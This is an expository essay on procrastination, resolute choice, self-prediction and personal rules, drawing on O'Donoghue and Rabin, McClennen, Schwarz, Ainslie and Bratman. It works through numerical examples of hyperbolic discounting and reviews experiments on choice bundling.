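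Most people are probably somewhere between naive and sophisticated. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin 2000) studies people who are partly aware of their self-control problems and have several things they could do. Such a person may pass up a good option because she plans to do a better one, which she then never completes. For example, Professor Procrastinate might not write a short, useful review of a book because he means to write a long essay about it. Extra options can therefore make someone procrastinate who otherwise wouldn't, and people may procrastinate more over important goals than over unimportant ones.

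### Keeping a plan without outside force

The woman with the coupon would do best if she could stick to a plan to wait for the Johnny Depp film. To hold herself to it, she might give the coupon to a friend until week 4. O'Donoghue and Rabin point to alcohol clinics and Christmas savings clubs as evidence that some people know they need such help, since a naive person would see no reason to restrict herself.

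Edward McClennen argued in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that a rational person can sometimes keep to a plan without outside help, which he called resolute choice. A resolute person adopts the plan that looks best at the start and later acts on it because she adopted it, even if she would otherwise have chosen differently. A sophisticated person adopts only plans that she predicts she will want to follow at every step.

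McClennen argues for resoluteness largely on the ground that it can benefit a person's later selves as well as her earlier one. The coupon example fits this claim well. In week 1, a resolute person values waiting for the last film at 6.5, while a sophisticated person takes a film worth 3. In weeks 2 and 3, the resolute person still has a film to look forward to, whereas the sophisticated person has already used her coupon. So at every stage the resolute person prefers the result of her plan to the result of correctly predicting her later choices. In week 3 she could do better still by abandoning the plan and taking a film worth 8 instead of waiting for one she values at 6.5. But she has that option only because she kept to the plan in weeks 1 and 2, and she would have used the coupon earlier if she had expected to abandon the plan.

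The report is a harder case. On the Saturday of week 1, writing it that day means a loss of 3 for her. If she were sophisticated, she would write in week 2, which on that first Saturday seems a loss of only 2.5. Her week-1 self is therefore worse off for keeping a plan to write in week 1, and no later self makes up for the loss. She does better only than a naive person, who would write in week 4, a loss of 6.5 from the same point of view. Anyone who thinks she should write in week 1 has to say that her earlier, more even-handed ranking should override her ranking on the day.

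Critics of resolute choice also ask what she is supposed to want when the tempting moment comes. If adopting the plan has changed her preferences, she no longer has a temptation to resist. If it hasn't, following the plan means doing something she likes less than an available alternative. McClennen answers that a preference for an act can depend on the plan it belongs to. The great film in week 3 might be more attractive considered alone than as a breach of a plan that has served her well. Spohn similarly held, in discussing the toxin puzzle, that being decided includes refusing to reconsider. Whether a particular person can do this depends partly on her psychology.

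### Plans one could choose and plans one could carry out

In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz distinguishes two senses in which a plan can be rational. A plan is choosable if it would be rational to choose it when the options are complete plans. It is implementable if it would be rational to follow it at each step. Before week 1, the plan to write the report in week 1 is choosable, but it isn't implementable if rationality means acting on the preferences one has at the time.

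Schwarz discusses an example from Arif Ahmed in which the two differ, at least under CDT, even though the person's preferences don't change and she learns nothing surprising. A reliable predictor has put $100 in an opaque box if it expected Nora to take only that box. The other box is empty. After choosing, but before looking inside, she has to bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

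| Nora's two choices | Predicted one box | Predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

While choosing between the boxes, Nora knows that she should later bet that the reliable predictor was right. If she is confident that it predicted she would take one box, she expects $125 from taking one and $25 from taking both, so she takes one. But under CDT, she couldn't choose taking one box and betting "right" as a single plan, because taking both boxes and betting "wrong" pays $50 more whatever the predictor did.

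Schwarz doesn't think this counts against CDT, because Nora can't also set her bet when she chooses between the boxes. She should therefore treat the bet as she would another person's act. Two players who defect in the prisoner's dilemma could have done better together, but neither could have brought that about alone. Choosing a whole plan assumes control that Nora doesn't have.

More control over later choices might even leave an agent worse off. In Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Nora can toss a coin to choose between the boxes, and the predictor can't foresee how it will land. Under the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, if she could fix both choices at once, the only plan she could settle on would be to toss the coin and bet "wrong". If the predictor is then equally likely to have filled the box or left it empty, she gets $75 on average. She gets $125 by making the two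 choices separately, so if somebody offered her the power to bind her later choice, she shouldn't use it.

This result depends on a predictor that responds to how much Nora controls, so we can infer little from it about ordinary procrastination. But Schwarz's general advice applies to the four Saturdays. If a woman can't settle in week 1 what she will do in week 2, she should predict it, as the sophisticated person does. McClennen would question whether she is unable to settle it.

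### Correcting for a later self who errs

A plan made early can also be worse than a decision made late, because the later self usually knows more. Suppose one of two acts will turn out to be worth 10 and the other 0, and Nora will learn which is which on Saturday. If she picks one now she can expect 5, but if she waits she will get 10. In general,

E[max V(A)] ≥ max E[V(A)]

where V(A) is the value that she will later assign to an act A, E is her present expectation, and each maximum is over the acts available. The left side is what she expects from letting her later self choose, and the right side is what she expects from choosing now.

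The argument for waiting assumes that her present estimate of an act is no higher than the estimate she expects to have later. This assumption can fail if she expects her later estimates to be wrong in a predictable direction. It can also fail if committing early has an effect of its own, for instance on an opponent who can see commitments but can't predict what her later self will decide.

UDT1.01, a later variant of updateless decision theory, deals with this by having the later self adjust its estimates for errors that the earlier self had reason to expect. The agent leaves most decisions to its later self, which can depart from what the earlier self wanted if the consequences turn out to be much more important than the earlier self imagined.

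The woman might apply this correction to the report. Before week 1, she expects that on Saturday she will weigh that day's cost twice as heavily as later ones. So on Saturday she halves that day's cost, compares 1.5 for writing now with 2.5 for writing next week, and writes. If a migraine doubles the cost of writing that day to 6, she halves it to 3, compares that with 2.5, and waits, whereas under a rigid plan she would have had to write anyway.

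This seems right if her bias is a mistake. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that George Akerlof described procrastination in roughly this way, as an illusion that makes doing a task today look worse than it is by the person's own true preferences. But if each day she really cares more about that day, her earlier self is overruling a preference rather than correcting an estimate. UDT1.01 also needs the later self to apply the correction. Software could do this automatically, but the woman must choose to apply it on Saturday, when she would rather go to the cinema.

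### Whether past failure settles what one will do

The sophisticated person, the actualist and Schwarz all rely on people predicting their own conduct, and the obvious evidence is their past conduct. If Procrastinate has accepted ten reviews and written two, an editor who knew this would give him about a 20% chance of writing the next one.

Berislav Marušić argues in *Evidence and Agency* (2015) that Procrastinate needn't reach the same conclusion about himself. If writing the review is up to him, he settles whether he will write it by deciding whether to, and he should base that decision on his reasons for writing. If he instead looked up his record and reported that he probably won't, he would be treating his own choice as if it were somebody else's. Marušić compares this to what Jean-Paul Sartre called bad faith. Levi and Spohn made a related point about the acts a person is currently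 choosing between, and Marušić extends it to later acts that a person is promising or resolving to perform.

He thinks past failures are evidence that something is difficult, and that a person who resolves to do it has to take that difficulty into account. Procrastinate might need to start on the day the book arrives, or decide that the review isn't worth the effort it would take him.

The naive person on the four Saturdays is only an apparent counterexample. Each week, her belief that she will write the report the following week leaves her worse off because she uses it as a reason to go to the cinema that day. Resolving to write next week might still help her to write then. But when she is deciding whether to put the report off, she would do better to judge by her record, even though it is difficult to resolve sincerely to do something while expecting not to do it.

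The editor also relies on Procrastinate's answer, and she has no reason to share his point of view. He could tell her about his record and let her decide whether to take the risk.

For a securitist, what he intended on each occasion matters as well as how often he failed. Suppose he accepted eight of the ten reviews with a vague idea of writing them some time, and wrote none. For the other two, he set aside the first free morning after the book arrived, and wrote both. Two successes are weak evidence, but they suggest that he could secure the next review by making the same arrangement, in which case he ought to accept. If he had made that arrangement all ten times and still written only two, he would have good reason to decline.

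## Repeated temptation and choosing for a whole series

Professor Procrastinate had one review to write, but many temptations recur in almost the same form. Suppose Nora eats out every third evening. Each time, she can order a second glass of wine, worth 5 to her at once, or stop at one glass and have a clear head the next day, worth 9. A week before a dinner, she prefers the clear head, but at the table she prefers the wine.

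The psychiatrist George Ainslie thinks people resist such temptations mainly by treating today's choice as a choice about the whole series. If he is right, Nora's program is a rule about second glasses, and tonight's order is only one case it covers.

### How delay changes value

In experiments with people and animals, the value of a reward usually falls steeply over the first part of a delay and more slowly after that. This pattern is known as hyperbolic discounting, and its simplest formula is

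Value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

where k measures impatience. If k is 1 and Nora counts the delay in days, then at the table the wine is worth 5 and the clear head 9/2, or 4.5, so she orders the wine. Five days earlier, the wine was worth 5/6, or 0.83, and the clear head 9/7, or 1.29. She prefers the clear head until about six hours before she could have the wine, and then changes her mind without having learned anything new.

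Now suppose that a single choice settles several dinners. Nora adds up the discounted values of all the rewards:

| Dinners settled by one choice | Wine every time | Clear head every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 6.25 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 7.46 | 8.24 |

The second dinner is three days away, so she values its wine at 1.25 and a clear head the next day at 1.8. An extra day's wait matters less when both rewards are distant, so every dinner except tonight's counts in favour of the clear head.

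Exponential discounting, in which each day of delay reduces value by the same proportion, produces no such reversal. If a day's delay halves the value of a reward, then for one dinner the wine is worth 5 and the clear head 4.5, and for four dinners they are worth 5.71 and 5.14. Three more days of delay divide both values by eight, so whichever option is worth more at one dinner is worth more at all of them. The present bias of the woman with the four Saturdays, however, produces a reversal. If Nora counted everything after today at half its value, two dinners would be worth 7.5 with the wine and 9 without it.

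Not everybody discounts hyperbolically. In some studies of financial decisions, an exponential curve described about half of the adults better.

### Tonight as a test case

Tonight, Nora can't fix what she will order at later dinners. According to the theory Ainslie sets out in *Recursive Self-Prediction in Self-Control and its Failure* (2009), she can still link the dinners by treating tonight's choice as a test of what she will do at the others. If she expects to repeat tonight's choice, she compares whole columns of the table. Ainslie calls the resulting policies personal rules.

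A personal rule leaves the tempting option available, unlike a precommitment, which removes it in advance. Even a pigeon can learn to precommit. In an experiment by Ainslie, pigeons got a little food soon if they pecked a red key, and more food later if they didn't. Some learned to peck a green key beforehand, which kept the red one from appearing. Nora could do something similar by asking the waiter to refuse her a second glass of wine.

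Ainslie compares the successive selves of a person tempted to drink to players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each would like to drink while all the others abstain. In a review of Ainslie's book *Breakdown of Will*, Scott-Kakures (2002) describes the will on this view as a bargaining situation between interests that partly cooperate. No later self has a motive to punish an earlier one for drinking, but Ainslie thinks a loss of confidence has the same effect as punishment. A later self who no longer expects the rule against drinking to hold has less reason to keep it.

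The link between dinners doesn't have to be perfect. Say that Nora looks four dinners ahead. Stopping at one glass costs her 0.5 tonight, and as she values it now, stopping at the other three would gain her 1.28. If stopping tonight raises her chance of stopping at each of those by x, she does better to stop when

1.28x > 0.5

so x has to be above 39 percentage points. If she looked only two dinners ahead, it would have to be above 91.

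Her choice can therefore depend on how much she trusts herself. Suppose she is sure that drinking tonight would lead her to drink at the later dinners too. If she thinks that stopping tonight would give her a 50% chance of stopping at each of them, her expected later gain from stopping is 0.64, and she stops. Then she notices that the restaurant is unusually good, and realizes that she could find an excuse like that anywhere. Her confidence falls to 30%, the expected gain falls to 0.38, and she orders the wine, although neither the wine nor the clear head has changed in value. Ainslie calls this recursive self-prediction, because her forecast affects her choice, which affects her forecast. He suggests that this is why people can't reliably predict such choices, even their own, and why the choices feel free.

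Like Marušić, *Prediction and Decision* (2026) separates the question of whether one will do something from the question of whether to do it. Nora's forecast about later dinners answers the first kind of question, but, unusually, she uses it as a reason when deciding what to do tonight.

However, the series can't have a known end. If Nora knew which dinner was the last, backward induction would lead her to drink at every one, as it led both players to defect throughout the ten-round prisoner's dilemma.

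### Experiments on choosing in series

In 2001, Kirby and Guastello offered students a choice between a smaller reward immediately and a larger one a week later, using both money and pizza. Some students made a new choice every week for five weeks. Others chose once, in the first week, for all five weeks, and they were much more likely to take the larger rewards. In a third condition, the experimenters suggested to students that their first choice would predict their later ones, but left them free to choose differently each week. According to Ainslie, the suggestion moderately increased their patience. The effect was statistically significant for pizza but not for money.

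Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues, in *The relationship between addiction and reward bundling* (2011), compared smokers and non-smokers among student volunteers in Cape Town. They suspected that people with addictions are less inclined to see a decision as part of a sequence. The smokers chose the larger, later reward more often when the experimenters either suggested that the choices were linked or made them choose once for the whole series, and this effect grew with experience. The non-smokers' choices didn't change in either condition. Perhaps they were already thinking of the series without help, as Ainslie's theory would suggest, or they may have found the suggestion unconvincing.

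*Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a 2019 systematic review, identified four experiments on bundling, the usual name for combining choices in this way. In three of them, bundling made people more patient.

In the earlier experiments with people, bundling also increased the total amount at stake, and people tend to discount large sums less steeply than small ones. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, removed this complication. They recruited 252 adults online and offered them imaginary choices between $500, starting now, and $1,000, starting later. The money came as a single payment or in three or nine instalments, so the totals stayed the same. By adjusting the delay, Stein and Madden found the point at which each person liked the two options equally. They left 30 people who failed attention checks out of the main analysis. The table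 compares the typical delay before the first of the larger payments with the delay that the hyperbolic formula implies for somebody who would wait 266 days for a single payment:

| Number of payments | Delay people accepted | Delay implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 266 days | – |
| 3 | 443 days | 407 days |
| 9 | 715 days | 653 days |

The averages are fairly close, but individuals varied so much that Stein and Madden couldn't confirm the formula was accurate within the small margin they had set.

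Another study of smokers, *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* (2022), found a larger effect for losses than for gains. That could be useful in treatment, since much of the harm from smoking is a delayed loss.

In most of these experiments, the experimenter tied the choices together. The students who chose for all five weeks at once were also precommitting, since four of their five choices concerned later weeks, and a hyperbolic discounter often prefers the larger reward when both are still distant. Their patience therefore supports the idea that people add up discounted values, but it doesn't show that anybody would keep to a rule they were free to break. Ainslie and a colleague got the same result with rats choosing between amounts of sugar water, though rats presumably have no personal rules.

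The suggestion conditions come closer to Ainslie's theory, because people could still change their minds each time. But the experimenter still supplied the idea of a series, and the effect was smaller. The students who chose week by week without any suggestion were the least patient, so if they bundled their choices at all, they did so only weakly.

Ainslie accepts that bundling by self-prediction alone "does not lend itself to experimental test". He relies instead on thought experiments and the common experience of dieters and others who worry about setting a bad precedent. In *The Subjective Experience of Intertemporal Bargaining* (2012), he also concedes that if bundling is central to how people form intentions, it has received surprisingly little recognition.

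Thinking about the series might even make people less patient. Some psychologists have proposed that someone choosing between a tasty breakfast and a healthy one is more likely to pick the tasty one if she knows she will face the same choice over the next few days. She can tell herself that she will eat the healthy one tomorrow. She is thinking of the later breakfasts, but she doesn't believe that today's choice affects them. So Ainslie's theory requires a person to be aware of the series and also to believe that she can't easily make an exception of today.

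### Evidence about later choices, or an effect on them

The philosopher Michael Bratman objects that tonight's choice is only evidence about Nora's later ones. Stopping at one glass may show her that she is the kind of person who stops, but it doesn't make her stop on later nights. If she refuses a second glass to get this good news, she reasons like someone who takes only one box in Newcomb's problem because doing so is a sign that the money is there.

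Suppose, for instance, that an unchangeable trait determines how often Nora gives in. Her choice tonight would reveal the trait, much as chewing gum reveals the gene in Yudkowsky's case, but it wouldn't affect any later dinner. So under CDT, she should have the wine.

Ainslie answers that a lapse has real effects. One piece of chocolate doesn't noticeably change a dieter's weight, but it can make her stop expecting to stick to her diet. She then has less to lose by giving in to the next temptation, so she is more likely to give in. Tonight's choice therefore influences later ones causally, through her memory, and a follower of CDT can take this into account. Under either theory, Nora should stop if doing so raises her probability of stopping at each later dinner by more than 39 percentage points. But under EDT she counts the whole change that her choice makes to her forecast, while under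 CDT she counts only the part that her choice would cause.

If Nora is going to forget tonight's dinner completely, her choice would still be evidence about her later choices, so under EDT she could still have a reason to stop. But a lapse she can't remember can't damage her confidence, so the CDT reason to stop would be gone. Ainslie's answer seems right for people who keep track of their lapses, as most dieters probably do.

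The causal effect that Ainslie describes still depends on how her later self interprets what she remembers, because a lapse lowers her confidence only if she takes it as evidence about what she will do next. She might learn a lot from a lapse in the first week of a new resolution. She should learn very little from one second glass after 200 dinners at which she stopped, or from stopping once after 200 at which she didn't. The effect is therefore likely to be largest when a rule is new, and a person with a long record of failure may not be able to rely on it.

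Richard Holton's *Strength of Will* (2009) compares Ainslie's idea with self-signalling, acting to get a favourable sign about oneself. In an experiment by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky, people kept their hands in cold water for longer if they believed that this indicated a strong heart. If they know they are doing it to get the sign, the sign loses its value, because keeping their hands in longer doesn't strengthen their hearts. Holton thinks that resisting temptation may be different. Someone who refrains from smoking because she wants to see herself as a person who can refrain really is refraining, rather than trying to produce a sign of some hidden condition. This answers the worry that such people deceive themselves about what they are doing now. But whether they will refrain next month is a separate fact, so Bratman's question about later choices remains.

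Bratman has his own explanation of how keeping a rule can be rational, which doesn't depend on what tonight's choice reveals about other nights. Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, uses a case like Nora's, in which a second glass of wine at dinner would spoil an evening's work. The diner has a policy of drinking one glass, and at the table she wants two just this once. Bratman gives two reasons why she may rationally keep to the policy:

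- The policy organises her thought and action over time, while her wish for this glass concerns only the present. The policy therefore has a better claim to represent where she stands.
- She knows that she would later regret the second glass and would be glad to have refused it. Someone who makes plans normally identifies with how she will see things later, so this knowledge can take away the authority of her present preference.

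Bratman rejects following policies blindly, which he calls policy worship. Normally, a clear preference for something else is enough reason to depart from a policy. He thinks temptation is different because the person expects to regret giving in. This expected regret also separates temptation from Kavka's toxin puzzle, because someone who drank the toxin after the money was already hers would have little reason to be glad she did.

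Holton's example of Yuri raises a difficulty for Bratman's test about regret. Yuri loves both Tonia and Lara, and promises himself to whichever he is with. He should clearly commit to one of them, but he might be contented by nature and regret neither choice, or discontented and regret both. In either case, the test gives him no reason to keep to a commitment, though it would still be rational for him to do so.

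Bratman and Ainslie disagree most clearly about a temptation that will never return. If tonight is Nora's last dinner out, and her choice has no bearing on any other temptation, Ainslie's theory gives her no reason to refuse the wine. On Bratman's account she may still have a reason, since she can expect that tomorrow she will regret drinking it.

### "Just this once"

Over four dinners, Nora's best plan isn't to stop at one glass every time. As she sees it tonight, she would do better to drink now and stop at the other three:

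| Plan for four dinners | Value tonight |
|---|---|
| Wine every time | 7.46 |
| Clear head every time | 8.24 |
| Wine tonight, then a clear head every time | 8.74 |

If she could count on that plan, she should have the wine. But in three days the same comparison will favour another exception. If she gives in each time, she drinks at every dinner, which is the worst of the three plans. She makes the same mistake as the naive person on the four Saturdays, who always planned to write the report the following week.

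Some exceptions are safer because Nora can't choose when they apply. If she drinks a second glass of wine only on her birthday, that is little evidence of what she will do on other evenings, since birthdays are now outside the series. An exception for unusually good restaurants is riskier, because she can find something unusual about most restaurants once she wants the wine. Ainslie calls such excuses loopholes. Even before she uses a loophole, she can lose confidence in the rule if she thinks she might try it and later judge it a lapse.

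Nora's problem resembles Hanson's question about which program an object is running. A second glass on her birthday fits the rule "one glass, except on birthdays", but it also fits "one glass, except on special occasions" and "one glass, unless I really want two". The first two rules take the occasion as input data. The third hardly restricts her, because it allows two glasses whenever she really wants them. If Nora later remembers the evening as an instance of the third rule, she loses the protection she thought she had, whatever she meant at the time.

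One solution is to allow no exceptions, but that has a drawback too. Suppose that tomorrow is a day off, so a clear head is worth only 4. Then the wine is the better choice from any distance. With a day's delay, the clear head is worth 2 tonight, so Nora loses 3 by refusing the wine. But if she is certain that any second glass would end her rule, and she looks 20 dinners ahead, she expects to lose about 3.3 by drinking it. Because 3.3 is more than 3, she refuses a drink that she would have been right to enjoy.

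A rule without exceptions also makes each lapse more damaging. If Nora sees one forbidden glass as proof that the rule has failed, she may no longer be confident enough for stopping to seem worthwhile, and may drink at every dinner. If she had decided well beforehand that evenings before a day off don't count, she could have had the wine that night and still expected to stop at one glass three days later. Ainslie thinks self-prediction is easiest to recognise where it has become extreme, as in obsessive-compulsive personality disorder, or in people who have lost control in one area of their lives.
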